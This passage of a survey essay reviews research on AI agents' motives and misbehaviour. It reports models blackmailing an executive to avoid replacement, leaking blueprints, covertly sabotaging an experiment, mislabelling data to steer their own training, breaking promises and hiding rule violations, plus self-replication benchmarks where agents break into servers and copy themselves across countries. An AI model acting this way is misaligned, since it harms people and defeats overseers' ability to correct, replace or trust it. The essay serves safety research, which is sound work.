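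Readers can also infer too much from what a steered model writes. *The Pain Axis* (2026) reports steering 25 models along a direction associated with pain, and cautions that adding any direction makes a model favour words associated with it. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that emotion steering works even in a model with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. If a model this simple responds to steering, the response alone is poor evidence of a rich emotional life.

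These are good objections to saying that Claude has emotions, but they don't affect whether internal states drive action, because changing the pattern changed how often the model made threats. A threatening email does the same harm whether the model was desperate or was working out what a desperate assistant would write. Anthropic defends the psychological vocabulary on similar grounds, since "desperate" refers to a measurable pattern with demonstrated effects. The same goes for "belief" and "plan" as names for thought-like states.

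The label still matters for predicting new cases. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) suggests that the vectors reflect something broader than emotion: how the model represents its situation. Stories about desperate people also tend to contain deadlines, threats and a shortage of options, so a pattern extracted from them could capture all of these. The emotional and situational interpretations both predict most of Anthropic's results, but they differ on situations that encourage misconduct without being emotional, which a monitor that measured only desperation might miss.

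### Knowing without doing

A state that can drive action doesn't always do so. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game in which each of several buttons pays out a random amount around a hidden average, and the player has 50 presses to earn as much as possible. A good player must sometimes try unfamiliar buttons in case they pay more. A standard method scores each button by adding its average payout so far to a bonus that shrinks as the player tries it more, then presses the button with the highest score.

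The researchers asked Gemma 2 27B, which Google released in 2024, to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. In 64 games, its reasoning identified the right button 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time (64% according to the paper's introduction) it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

When the researchers had the model try every button once at the start, it came close to the best possible play, so its main problem was that it didn't try enough unfamiliar options. The gap therefore doesn't look like a general inability to act on reasons. Further training that rewarded good results narrowed it in smaller versions of Gemma 2. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* mentions the simple remedy of having the model write the method as a program for an ordinary computer to run. Whether a model has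 the gap may therefore depend on its harness.

*PaperGuide* (2026) reports a similar test with three buttons on Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, also from 2024. Qwen reasoned correctly in 13.7% of steps and pressed the right button in 41.6% of those, compared with the one-third expected from pressing at random. PaperGuide-7B, a model for reading research papers, reasoned correctly in 16.5% of steps and pressed the right button in 50.3% of those. The gap between reasoning and action therefore reappeared, but both models reasoned incorrectly far more often than they reasoned correctly and then pressed the wrong button.

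None of these models resembles the leading agents of late 2026. Those agents can complete programming tasks that take a skilled person many hours, which they could hardly do if they failed to act on most of their correct conclusions. The gap between what models conclude and what they do has therefore probably become much smaller, at least in that kind of work. The older results still show that a model can reach a conclusion, state it correctly and then do something else.

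### Stated values and choices

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) tested whether models choose in line with the values they profess. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as work and religion, to make 132 scenarios. For each scenario and each of 56 values from a standard psychological list, such as loyalty and social power, they generated one action that expressed the value and one that went against it, for a total of 14,784 actions. They asked seven models how far they agreed with each value, and separately which of the two actions they would choose.

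The models' stated values conflicted with the actions they chose in 14% to 19% of cases, least often for GPT-4o and most often for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025 and the newest model tested. In a scenario about work in India, for example, a model rejected social power as a value but chose to make its team's decisions and enforce its own deadlines. GPT-3.5 Turbo's conflicts were nearly all of this kind, while Claude Sonnet 4 usually endorsed a value and then chose against it.

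Shen and colleagues also report a stricter measure, the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and here depends on how well the two sets of answers match on the rarer "disagree" responses. GPT-4o-mini scored highest, at 0.56, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 0.18. The gap looks larger in these scores than in the percentages, partly because 70% to 80% of the answers were "agree". But two unrelated sets of answers with that proportion of "agree" would match 58% to 68% of the time by chance, so a match of 85% is less impressive than it seems.

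A bigger limitation is that the models in the study took no action. Each chose between two written descriptions, with no middle option, so the study compares two kinds of answer. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, went further by having models write advice for people facing dilemmas. Each model first stated which of ten values the advice should encourage or discourage. It then wrote the advice, once immediately and once after four steps of reasoning, and other language models judged which values the advice expressed. The table gives the match between stated and expressed values on 500 dilemmas, where 1 is perfect and random answers score about 0.3.

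| Model | Advice written immediately | Advice written after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Reasoning slightly weakened the match in three models and strengthened it in Gemini 3 Flash, the most recent of the four. Rakshit and colleagues found that GPT-4o often brought up values such as power and achievement in its reasoning and then left them out of its advice. They treat this as a failure, but a good adviser may consider ambition and decide it shouldn't affect the answer. The judging models also agreed with human judges only fairly well.

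*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared ten language models with 47 people and found that, in both groups, the values they declared only weakly matched the values behind their choices in specific situations. A mismatch therefore can't show that a system has no values unless it also shows that people have none. But because the match is weak, asking a model about its values is a poor way to predict what it will do.

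### Why a chain of thought is only partial evidence

Reading a model's chain of thought is much easier than studying its activations, and the text does affect what the model does. Okcu and colleagues showed this effect with gpt-oss-20b in the simulated mazes described earlier. They gave the model one maze position with the start of its reasoning about another, then made it choose a move at once. The model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that fitted the reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made in the position it was given.

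Adding one sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct could change its move. The model always switched to the suggested move if the probability of the move it would eventually have made was still below 0.7, and it switched in 62.5% of cases even when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed its choice only 9.6% of the time.

Editing activations worked far less well. A probe could detect how settled the model's choice was from its activations during the last few words of reasoning. But adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction. Replacing all the activations from up to 12 of the latest tokens (words or parts of words) with those from another decision produced the other decision's move 20.8% of the time. These results don't show that the model ignored the state the probe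 detected, because the choice may depend on activations elsewhere in the network, or the edits may have been too crude.

A model can also settle on a choice before its written reasoning states one. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. Among 753 decisions where the text eventually announced a choice, the preference had nearly always settled first, typically 523 tokens earlier. Someone reading the text at that point would have thought the model was still deciding. The later reasoning may still have mattered, since about half of the decisions settled only in the second half, and an added sentence could often redirect the model even when its preference was already strong.

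Some causes of a model's behavior don't appear in the text it writes. When Anthropic weakened Claude's "calm" vector, Claude cheated more often, and its reasoning was full of capital letters and open talk of cheating. Strengthening the "desperate" vector increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the reasoning stayed methodical and composed, with no sign of desperation.

Whether an agent's stated beliefs drive its actions matters when a developer has to explain the agent's misconduct, as Anthropic did when it analysed what its Claude Mythos 5 model believed during a security test. An agent that writes "this is only a simulation" before attacking a real target may have attacked because it believed that, or it may have already decided to attack, in which case the sentence had no effect. Investigators can test this by deleting or reversing the sentence and running the model again from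 that point. If the agent attacks just as often, the stated belief probably wasn't the reason.

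## Experiments that vary the goal, the pressure and the setting

Researchers can also learn what drives an agent by changing one feature of its situation at a time, without looking inside it. They might give it a goal or withhold one, threaten to replace it or promise to keep it, and then compare how often it misbehaves in each case. If the misbehaviour stops when the threat is removed, the threat was probably part of the cause.

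### Blackmail and espionage in a simulated company

The blackmail test described above, with the email assistant Alex, comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study of 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Alex could send messages without anyone's approval, and its instructions usually gave it the goal of serving American interests. It then read in the emails that the company was adopting a "global perspective", which Alex's successor would share. The researchers closed off gentler options, for example by implying that colleagues had already failed to change the mind of Kyle, the executive responsible for replacing Alex. In a separate espionage scenario, Alex worked for a military contractor, and someone claiming to represent a rival company that shared Alex's goal asked Alex for confidential blueprints.

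The study varied two possible triggers: a threat to replace the model and a conflict between its goal and the company's plans. When only the threat was present, Alex had no assigned goal and read in the emails that its successor would have exactly the same priorities. When only the conflict was present, the emails included a guarantee that Alex would stay in service. The table shows how often eight of the models took the harmful action, out of 100 runs each.

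| Model | Blackmail, with threat and conflict | Blackmail, with threat only | Espionage, with conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

With neither trigger, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak came in one of Llama 4 Maverick's 100 runs. The models still had sensitive information and the means to misuse it, so skill and access were not enough to cause the harm. The last column can't be compared directly with the others because it measures a different act. Claude Opus 4, however, was tested on the same act in both conditions, and it leaked the blueprints in 57% of runs with the conflict alone and in 96% when it also faced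 replacement.

GPT-4.1 blackmailed Kyle in 80% of runs when it had a goal to protect, but never when only its own replacement was at stake. Instrumental convergence predicts this pattern, since survival then mattered only as a means to the assigned goal. Claude Opus 4 usually blackmailed him even when it had no assigned goal and its successor was like-minded. This doesn't prove that it valued survival for its own sake. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical, but others doubted that the successor really had the same priorities, or reasoned that their removal must be a mistake because they had served the company well. Anthropic suspects a combination of these causes.

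The content of the goal also made a large difference. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals in the espionage scenario, each in conflict with the company's plans. It leaked the blueprints in 84% of runs when its goal was to protect individual autonomy and in 2% when its goal was to put ethical principles first. Blackmail and espionage remained common even when the instructions explicitly forbade using personal affairs as leverage and disclosing confidential information. Blackmail fell from 96% to 37% and espionage from 96% to 75%.

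In another version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to decide whether it was in a test or a real deployment before acting. Over 500 runs, it wrote that it was in a test 64.8% of the time and that the situation was real 21.4% of the time. It blackmailed Kyle in 6.5% of the runs it called a test and 55.1% of those it called real. The model may behave better when it suspects a test, but the researchers did not choose which belief it stated, so something else in its reasoning could have led it both to call the situation real and to blackmail Kyle.

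### How newer models do in the same test

Models released since then rarely fail these scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), which tests a method for improving models' ethical reasoning, reran the blackmail and espionage scenarios and found that every model refused to leak the documents. Some of the blackmail runs reached their length limit while the model was still deliberating, apparently moving towards a refusal. The paper concludes that a real test now needs harder and less public scenarios.

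*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains why the Claude 4 models failed and how Anthropic changed its training. Nearly all the safety training for those models consisted of ordinary chats without tool use. When the models controlled an email account in the test, they seem to have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI often go. In a related test, where the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

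Training a model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios only reduced its misbehaviour rate from 22% to 15%. When the model also explained its values in the examples, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations in which the model advised users on their own ethical dilemmas worked about as well.

A score of zero on the original test is therefore ambiguous. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios like the test, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) also mentions that when researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal representation of being in a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. So part of the improvement may depend on the model recognising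 the test, though the rate stayed far below the rates of 2025.

### New scenarios and unassigned aims

Lynch and colleagues also searched for new scenarios that would make 2026 models misbehave. In one, an AI agent at a fictional laboratory objects to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to withdraw consent, but the project's leader overrules it and schedules the experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, and in another eight it interfered but told the team. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in one of 20 runs, and the ten other models never did. But open interference was common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs.

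In another scenario, the agent learns that its company is overstating the safety of a new model, and the company's leaders tell it to drop the matter. Across 13 models, the agent sent confidential information outside the company in only 9 of 260 runs. An agent with little access of its own can also try to use someone else's. In an earlier run, Claude Opus 4.5 found its own routes to outsiders blocked, then gave a hesitant employee the evidence and drafted a message for her to post.

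Models sometimes act against instructions in these scenarios, but a further experiment gives better evidence that they do so to bring about an outcome. The researchers asked models to label 18 transcripts in which an AI system had refused its operator's instructions, such as instructions to maintain a system for surveilling citizens. The correct label was always "non-compliant". The researchers varied one sentence in the prompt, which said how developers would use the labels in training, and kept the transcripts the same.

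When told that the correct label would train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. The rate fell to 16.7% when the model was told that the wrong label would instead discourage the behaviour it described, and to 27.8% when it was told nothing about consequences. For Claude Opus 4.8, reversing the consequence lowered the rate from 74.4% to 3.3%. Models from other companies gave the wrong label at most 14.4% of the time. But the transcripts concerned values that Claude models tend to defend, so this isn't a fair comparison between companies.

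The expected effect of a label clearly influenced which label these models gave, whereas the models Järviniemi and colleagues tested misbehaved about as often whether or not the misbehavior would work. Nobody had assigned these models the goal of protecting future models' refusals. The goal probably came from values that Anthropic had trained into them, but Anthropic's published principles for Claude forbid unsanctioned attempts to influence its own training. When the researchers let the models decline to label a transcript, most of the Claude models usually declined. Some still gave the wrong label, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 26.7% of cases.

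### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A capable model may recognise a sentence in its prompt as part of a test. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Axel Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI evaluator Apollo Research avoided this problem by training new beliefs into the model. They wanted to know whether a model does what its users and developers want or whatever its grader will score highly. Both motives lead to the same behaviour when the grader rewards what users and developers want, so the researchers made the model believe that the grader rewards something different. The method has four steps.

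1. Pick a choice with no right answer, such as whether a program's text should be in single or double quotation marks.
2. Generate thousands of fictional documents, including news articles and company memos, which say that the grader rewards one style and users prefer the other.
3. Train one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning any preferences, and compare the styles they use.

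If *p*<sub>1</sub> is how often the model uses a style when it believes the grader wants it and users don't, and *p*<sub>2</sub> is how often it uses that style when it believes the reverse, the result is

Gap = ln(*p*<sub>1</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)) − ln(*p*<sub>2</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preferences over the users'. The documents describe only what the grader and users want, not how AI models respond, so the model can't simply copy behaviour it has read about.

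The researchers applied this method to four versions of o3, saved at different points in a single training run that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more strongly with the grader, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents set two of those three against each other, the versions' preference for one over the other changed much less. Later versions had therefore not just become more responsive to every authority they read about.

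A second experiment tested honesty instead of programming style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late version of o3 broke it 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time after reading the reverse. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The change in belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late version, but only about 2 in the early one. The researchers found a similar difference in a test where the model could falsify reports.

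The researchers had checked the method on copies of gpt-oss-120b, each of which they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom a copy had been trained to please, although the copy trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks. A version of the same model trained to cheat on programming tests also sided with the grader much more than the original did.

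This is strong evidence that training can give a model a goal nobody assigned, because the two copies differed only in what they had learned about the preferences of the grader and other people. It also fits the argument that working out what a grader rewards is useful in almost any task, although the experiment varied the amount of training rather than its variety. The increase was weak or uncertain on some tasks, and the models were unfinished. The method doesn't distinguish between a model pursuing a high score for its own sake and pursuing it as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself.

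### Agents with no task

All of these experiments gave the model a job to do. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave agents no job and told them they could do what they wanted. Whenever an agent finished a response, the harness restarted it with that response as a private note to itself. The agent could store notes and send messages to a human operator, who normally wrote only to answer its questions. Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run.

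The agent took up a project in seven of the 18 runs, experimented on its own thinking in four, and philosophised about its own nature in seven. GPT-5 and o3 always chose projects, while Claude Opus 4.1 always chose philosophy. In one run, o3 started from how ants find food and invented a search method based on scent trails that repel instead of attract. It analysed the method mathematically and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, so it worked through the code and found four mistakes. In another run, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly predicted what it would do first in the next cycle.

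The o3 run shows that an agent can choose an aim and work toward it for several cycles without a request. But a single model's aims varied from run to run, though the kind of activity stayed the same. For example, GPT-5 designed and revised artefacts in one run and built a system for organising its knowledge in another. The runs also didn't test for a goal in the behavioural sense, because no one obstructed a project to see whether the agent would find a way back to it.

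The instructions were not neutral either, since they described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. Szeider also set the models to produce output with little randomness, which makes it less surprising that some behaved alike in all three runs, though Grok 4 showed a different pattern each time.

The agents could have asked the operator for more time, better tools or other capabilities, but none did. None complained about its limits or tried to continue after its session ended. They had no tools for copying themselves or acting on the outside world, so these results don't show what an agent with more access would do.

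### How often models scheme unprompted

The blackmail rates come from situations that researchers designed to produce blackmail, so they don't measure how often models scheme (covertly work against the people they serve) in ordinary use. Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) come closer to measuring this in *Gram*. They placed Google's Gemini models in 17 simulated jobs, mostly in programming and research, where sabotage would bring some advantage. The models misbehaved in 2% to 3% of runs. The rate usually fell close to zero when the researchers made the settings more realistic and removed hints that encouraged misbehaviour.

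*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a post by Google DeepMind researchers, adds that the rate rose to as much as 8% when the AI model running the simulation tried to provoke misbehaviour. The post attributes most of the sabotage to two patterns. Gemini often recognised that a scenario was fictional and played the part of a misaligned AI. It could also pursue an assigned goal so aggressively that it ignored its user's unstated limits. In one scenario, Gemini misbehaved in 6.2% of runs when asked to summarise a budget that recommended replacing it. Removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights reduced this to 0.2%.

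The DeepMind researchers also gave Gemini models real work on the company's internal safety software, including programs that monitor models like Gemini. A model that wanted to escape monitoring could have tried to weaken those programs. None of the three Gemini 3 models schemed without special prompting. When the researchers added text encouraging the models to be aware of their situation or to pursue goals, only Gemini 3.1 Pro schemed, and only with two of the ten versions of the text. It schemed more often when it also had a hidden goal, such as winning legal personhood for language models. The test could therefore detect scheming, and the absence of scheming without special prompting wasn't due to a complete lack of ability.

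Other low rates of scheming might reflect a lack of ability. *SchemeArena* (2026) therefore measures separately whether agents scheme voluntarily and whether they can succeed with guidance. The models it tested, such as o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are much less capable than those of late 2026.

### Whether contrived scenarios create the behaviour

The DeepMind researchers object that most earlier tests put models in extreme situations with no harmless options, and that these tests may measure role-play or obedience to the prompt. Anthropic concedes much of this about its own study. Its researchers repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 misbehave more. They also placed the affair right next to the threat of replacement, and a model trained on stories may treat such a detail as significant.

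One answer is that a harmful act does the same damage whether or not the model was playing a part. In replies below their post, the DeepMind researchers add that a model that misbehaves whenever it meets certain phrases has an alignment problem, because nobody can keep all of those phrases out of real use. Scheming-like behaviour may also occur without an extreme setting. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, a forum post, describes a Gemini 3 agent from an official Google tutorial that received an unexpected result from one of its tools. The model wrote in its chain of thought that it could safely refuse to continue, but it broke an explicit rule and hid this from the user. One example can't show how often this happens, but nobody had been trying to provoke the model.

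Knowing that they are being tested can make models behave better or worse, which complicates the objection. It seems to have made Claude models behave better, so contrived tests may understate their misbehaviour. Gemini also usually behaved more safely when it recognised a test, but it sometimes concluded that the test was measuring its ability to deceive and tried to pass. In the scenario with the disputed experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in seven of the 12 runs where it wrote that it might be in a test and in four of the other eight, too small a difference to conclude much from.

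The objection is right about rates. Gemini 3.1 Pro committed covert sabotage in more than half of the runs in that scenario, but it committed none in DeepMind's realistic tasks unless the researchers prompted it. The rate in one scenario is therefore weak evidence of how often a model will misbehave elsewhere.

Comparisons within an experiment are more reliable, because the contrived details are the same in both conditions. The affair and the email access can't explain why models blackmailed Kyle when they were threatened but not otherwise. The artificiality of the labelling task can't explain why reversing one consequence changed the labels. But a model might respond to a threat only because the scene reads like fiction, in which case the same threat in an ordinary office might have no effect.

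## Tests of whether a system could keep itself running

A model that tries to avoid replacement can't achieve much if it can't keep itself running without its operators. Researchers test whether an agent could do this by giving it tasks such as copying itself to another computer or earning money, and recording how far it gets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that these tests measure capability, so even a perfect score would not show that a model would attempt any of this unprompted.

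*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test of propensity in which an automated process keeps scaling down the services an agent has deployed, and the researchers see whether the agent responds by copying itself. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tried to replicate under operational pressure.

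In 2023, when METR was still part of the Alignment Research Center, it began testing whether AI systems could keep themselves running. It tested simple agents, built on GPT-4 and Claude, on twelve tasks that involved gathering resources, copying themselves and adapting to surprises. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

### RepliBench

AISI's *RepliBench*, published in 2025, divides self-replication into four abilities and tests them separately, using 20 families of tasks. Agents work in a closed environment, mostly with simulated versions of outside services such as cloud companies and payment processors. One of the abilities is obtaining the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that a copy needs to run.

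| Ability | Example of a task | Results in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining money and computing power | Open an account with a cloud company | Good at renting computers and making cryptocurrency payments; some success at persuading simulated people to send money; complete failure at an identity check |
| Obtaining model weights | Move weights to another server despite security measures | Struggled against the more realistic defences |
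| Replicating onto new computers | Set up a copy that can then make a further copy | Struggled |
| Persisting over time | Build a system that controls a network of machines | Struggled to set up robust, lasting deployments |

The main score, called pass@10, is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>

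A pass@10 above 50% is a generous standard, since a model that succeeds in only 7% of its attempts has about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the seven models, met this standard in 15 of the 20 task families, but in only nine on their hardest variants.

Scores have risen quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 says that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 RepliBench evaluations, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by the summer of 2025. Models still did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at installing copies and keeping them running. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory, where a system would have to complete all the steps in order without being noticed.

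### Copying from end to end

Air and colleagues, at the nonprofit Palisade Research, tested a longer part of the process in a single test. They told each agent to break into a server that the researchers had deliberately made vulnerable, install a language model and its harness there, and start the copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, whose weights anyone can download. The Qwen models copied themselves. The table shows eight of the ten models tested.

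| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
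| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

Copies could also make further copies. In one demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers ended the experiment.

This is clear evidence that current models can replicate under favourable conditions. But the researchers supplied much of what an unaided system would have to find. The agent knew its target's address, and the target had suitable chips, one easily exploited weakness and no other defences. The agent never had to pay for anything or hide from anyone. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle in the real world would probably be finding machines that are powerful enough and vulnerable.

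In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined whether a replicating system would need such powerful machines. They tested models on cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters (weights) got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests, and Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match them by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its past rate.

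The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports critics' objection that the experiments did not show self-replication, since the controlling model ran on other hardware. This objection is serious because a copy that needs a model running elsewhere will stop working when someone switches that model off. It applies much less to Palisade's chain of Qwen models, in which each copy ran on the machine where it was installed and launched the next attack from there.

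While scores were rising, the leading companies gave these tests a smaller role in their safety rules. Air and colleagues report that OpenAI moved self-replication into a research category that no longer affects releases. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic dropped autonomous replication from the capabilities that trigger its "ASL-3" safeguards.

### From separate parts to the whole chain

RepliBench was meant to support a conclusion in one direction only. If a model can't do all of the component tasks, it probably can't replicate by itself, at least if AISI has identified the right components. Success on every component would not show that it can, because the probability of completing a chain is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

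P(whole chain) = *p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*n*</sub>

Each *p* is the chance of completing a step given that the earlier ones succeeded. Palisade's results for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B show the effect. Excluding refusals, the model took full control of the target in 64% of runs. In 50% of those, it launched a second agent to do the copying. That agent found the model's files in 80% of cases and transferred them in 75% of those, after which the copy always worked. Every stage succeeded at least 50% of the time, but the whole chain succeeded only 19% of the time.

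Testing only one stage can rank models in the wrong order. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 35 of the 36 runs it didn't refuse. On that stage alone, Opus 4 did at least as well, but it produced two working copies and Opus 4.6 produced 29.

Component tests also start each task from a clean, prepared state. In a real chain, the agent has to continue from whatever it left behind, often with its memory full of earlier work. But an agent that notices a mistake may be able to correct it, which makes the chain more likely to succeed than its first-attempt success rates suggest. How much this helps depends on the mistake. An agent can restart a failed download many times, but it may get only one chance to pass a bank's identity check before the bank blocks it.

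An October 2026 review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, found conflicting evidence on whether AI systems can self-replicate. It treated RepliBench as weak evidence against the ability to self-replicate, and work by Pan and colleagues, which tested a few integrated scenarios instead of many separate tasks, as weak evidence for it. Air and colleagues report that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters succeeded in 70% of their runs when it already had access to the target. The review concluded that a substantial gap remained between doing component tasks and replicating under realistic constraints.

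Both of those studies date from 2025, and Palisade's results narrow the gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, judged that the systems of the time could not combine several such abilities in sequence over long periods in real environments. Three months later, Palisade's agents did combine several in sequence, though for less than three hours and with nobody trying to stop them.

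### Time horizons

Staying in operation for months would require sustained work of many kinds. The best-known measure of sustained work is the time horizon described earlier, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to an agent's successes and failures on the same tasks:

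P(success) = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs to complete the task, *h* is the horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the S-shaped curve used earlier for propensities. When *t* equals *h*, the predicted chance of success is 50%.

GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest. The horizon is not how long GPT-5 can work alone before breaking down, or how long it needs to finish a task, since agents are usually several times faster than people at tasks they can do.

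Estimates for newer models are much less certain. In March 2026, shortly after METR corrected an error in its analysis, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a figure of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, down from METR's original 14.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because METR had few tasks hard enough for such a strong model to fail. In May, METR warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

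The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. Equal proportional increases in the horizon also don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI models, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

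In November, METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that models are still weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

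Time horizons probably overstate how well an agent could manage its own affairs. METR's original tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR found that agents do worse on messier work. An agent that had to support itself would have to decide what needed doing, often without finding out quickly whether it had chosen well.

But an agent may not need a long time horizon to keep itself running for a long time. METR notes that a thousand separate one-hour problems do not add up to a thousand-hour task, and much of staying in operation may consist of short chores, such as paying a bill or restarting a program. The agent would have to do these reliably. If it had a 99% chance of doing everything essential each week, and any failure shut it down permanently, it would have a 59% chance of still running after a year. At 80% a week, it would have almost no chance. METR does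 not report horizons at 99% reliability, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

### Agents that run businesses

Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, tests sustained work by putting agents in charge of small businesses. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. GPT-6 Astra's average works out to about $1.77 an hour over the year. Air and colleagues put the cost of renting hardware for Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, so the simulated business could roughly have paid for the hardware to run a small model. GPT-6 Astra is much larger and would probably cost far more to run.

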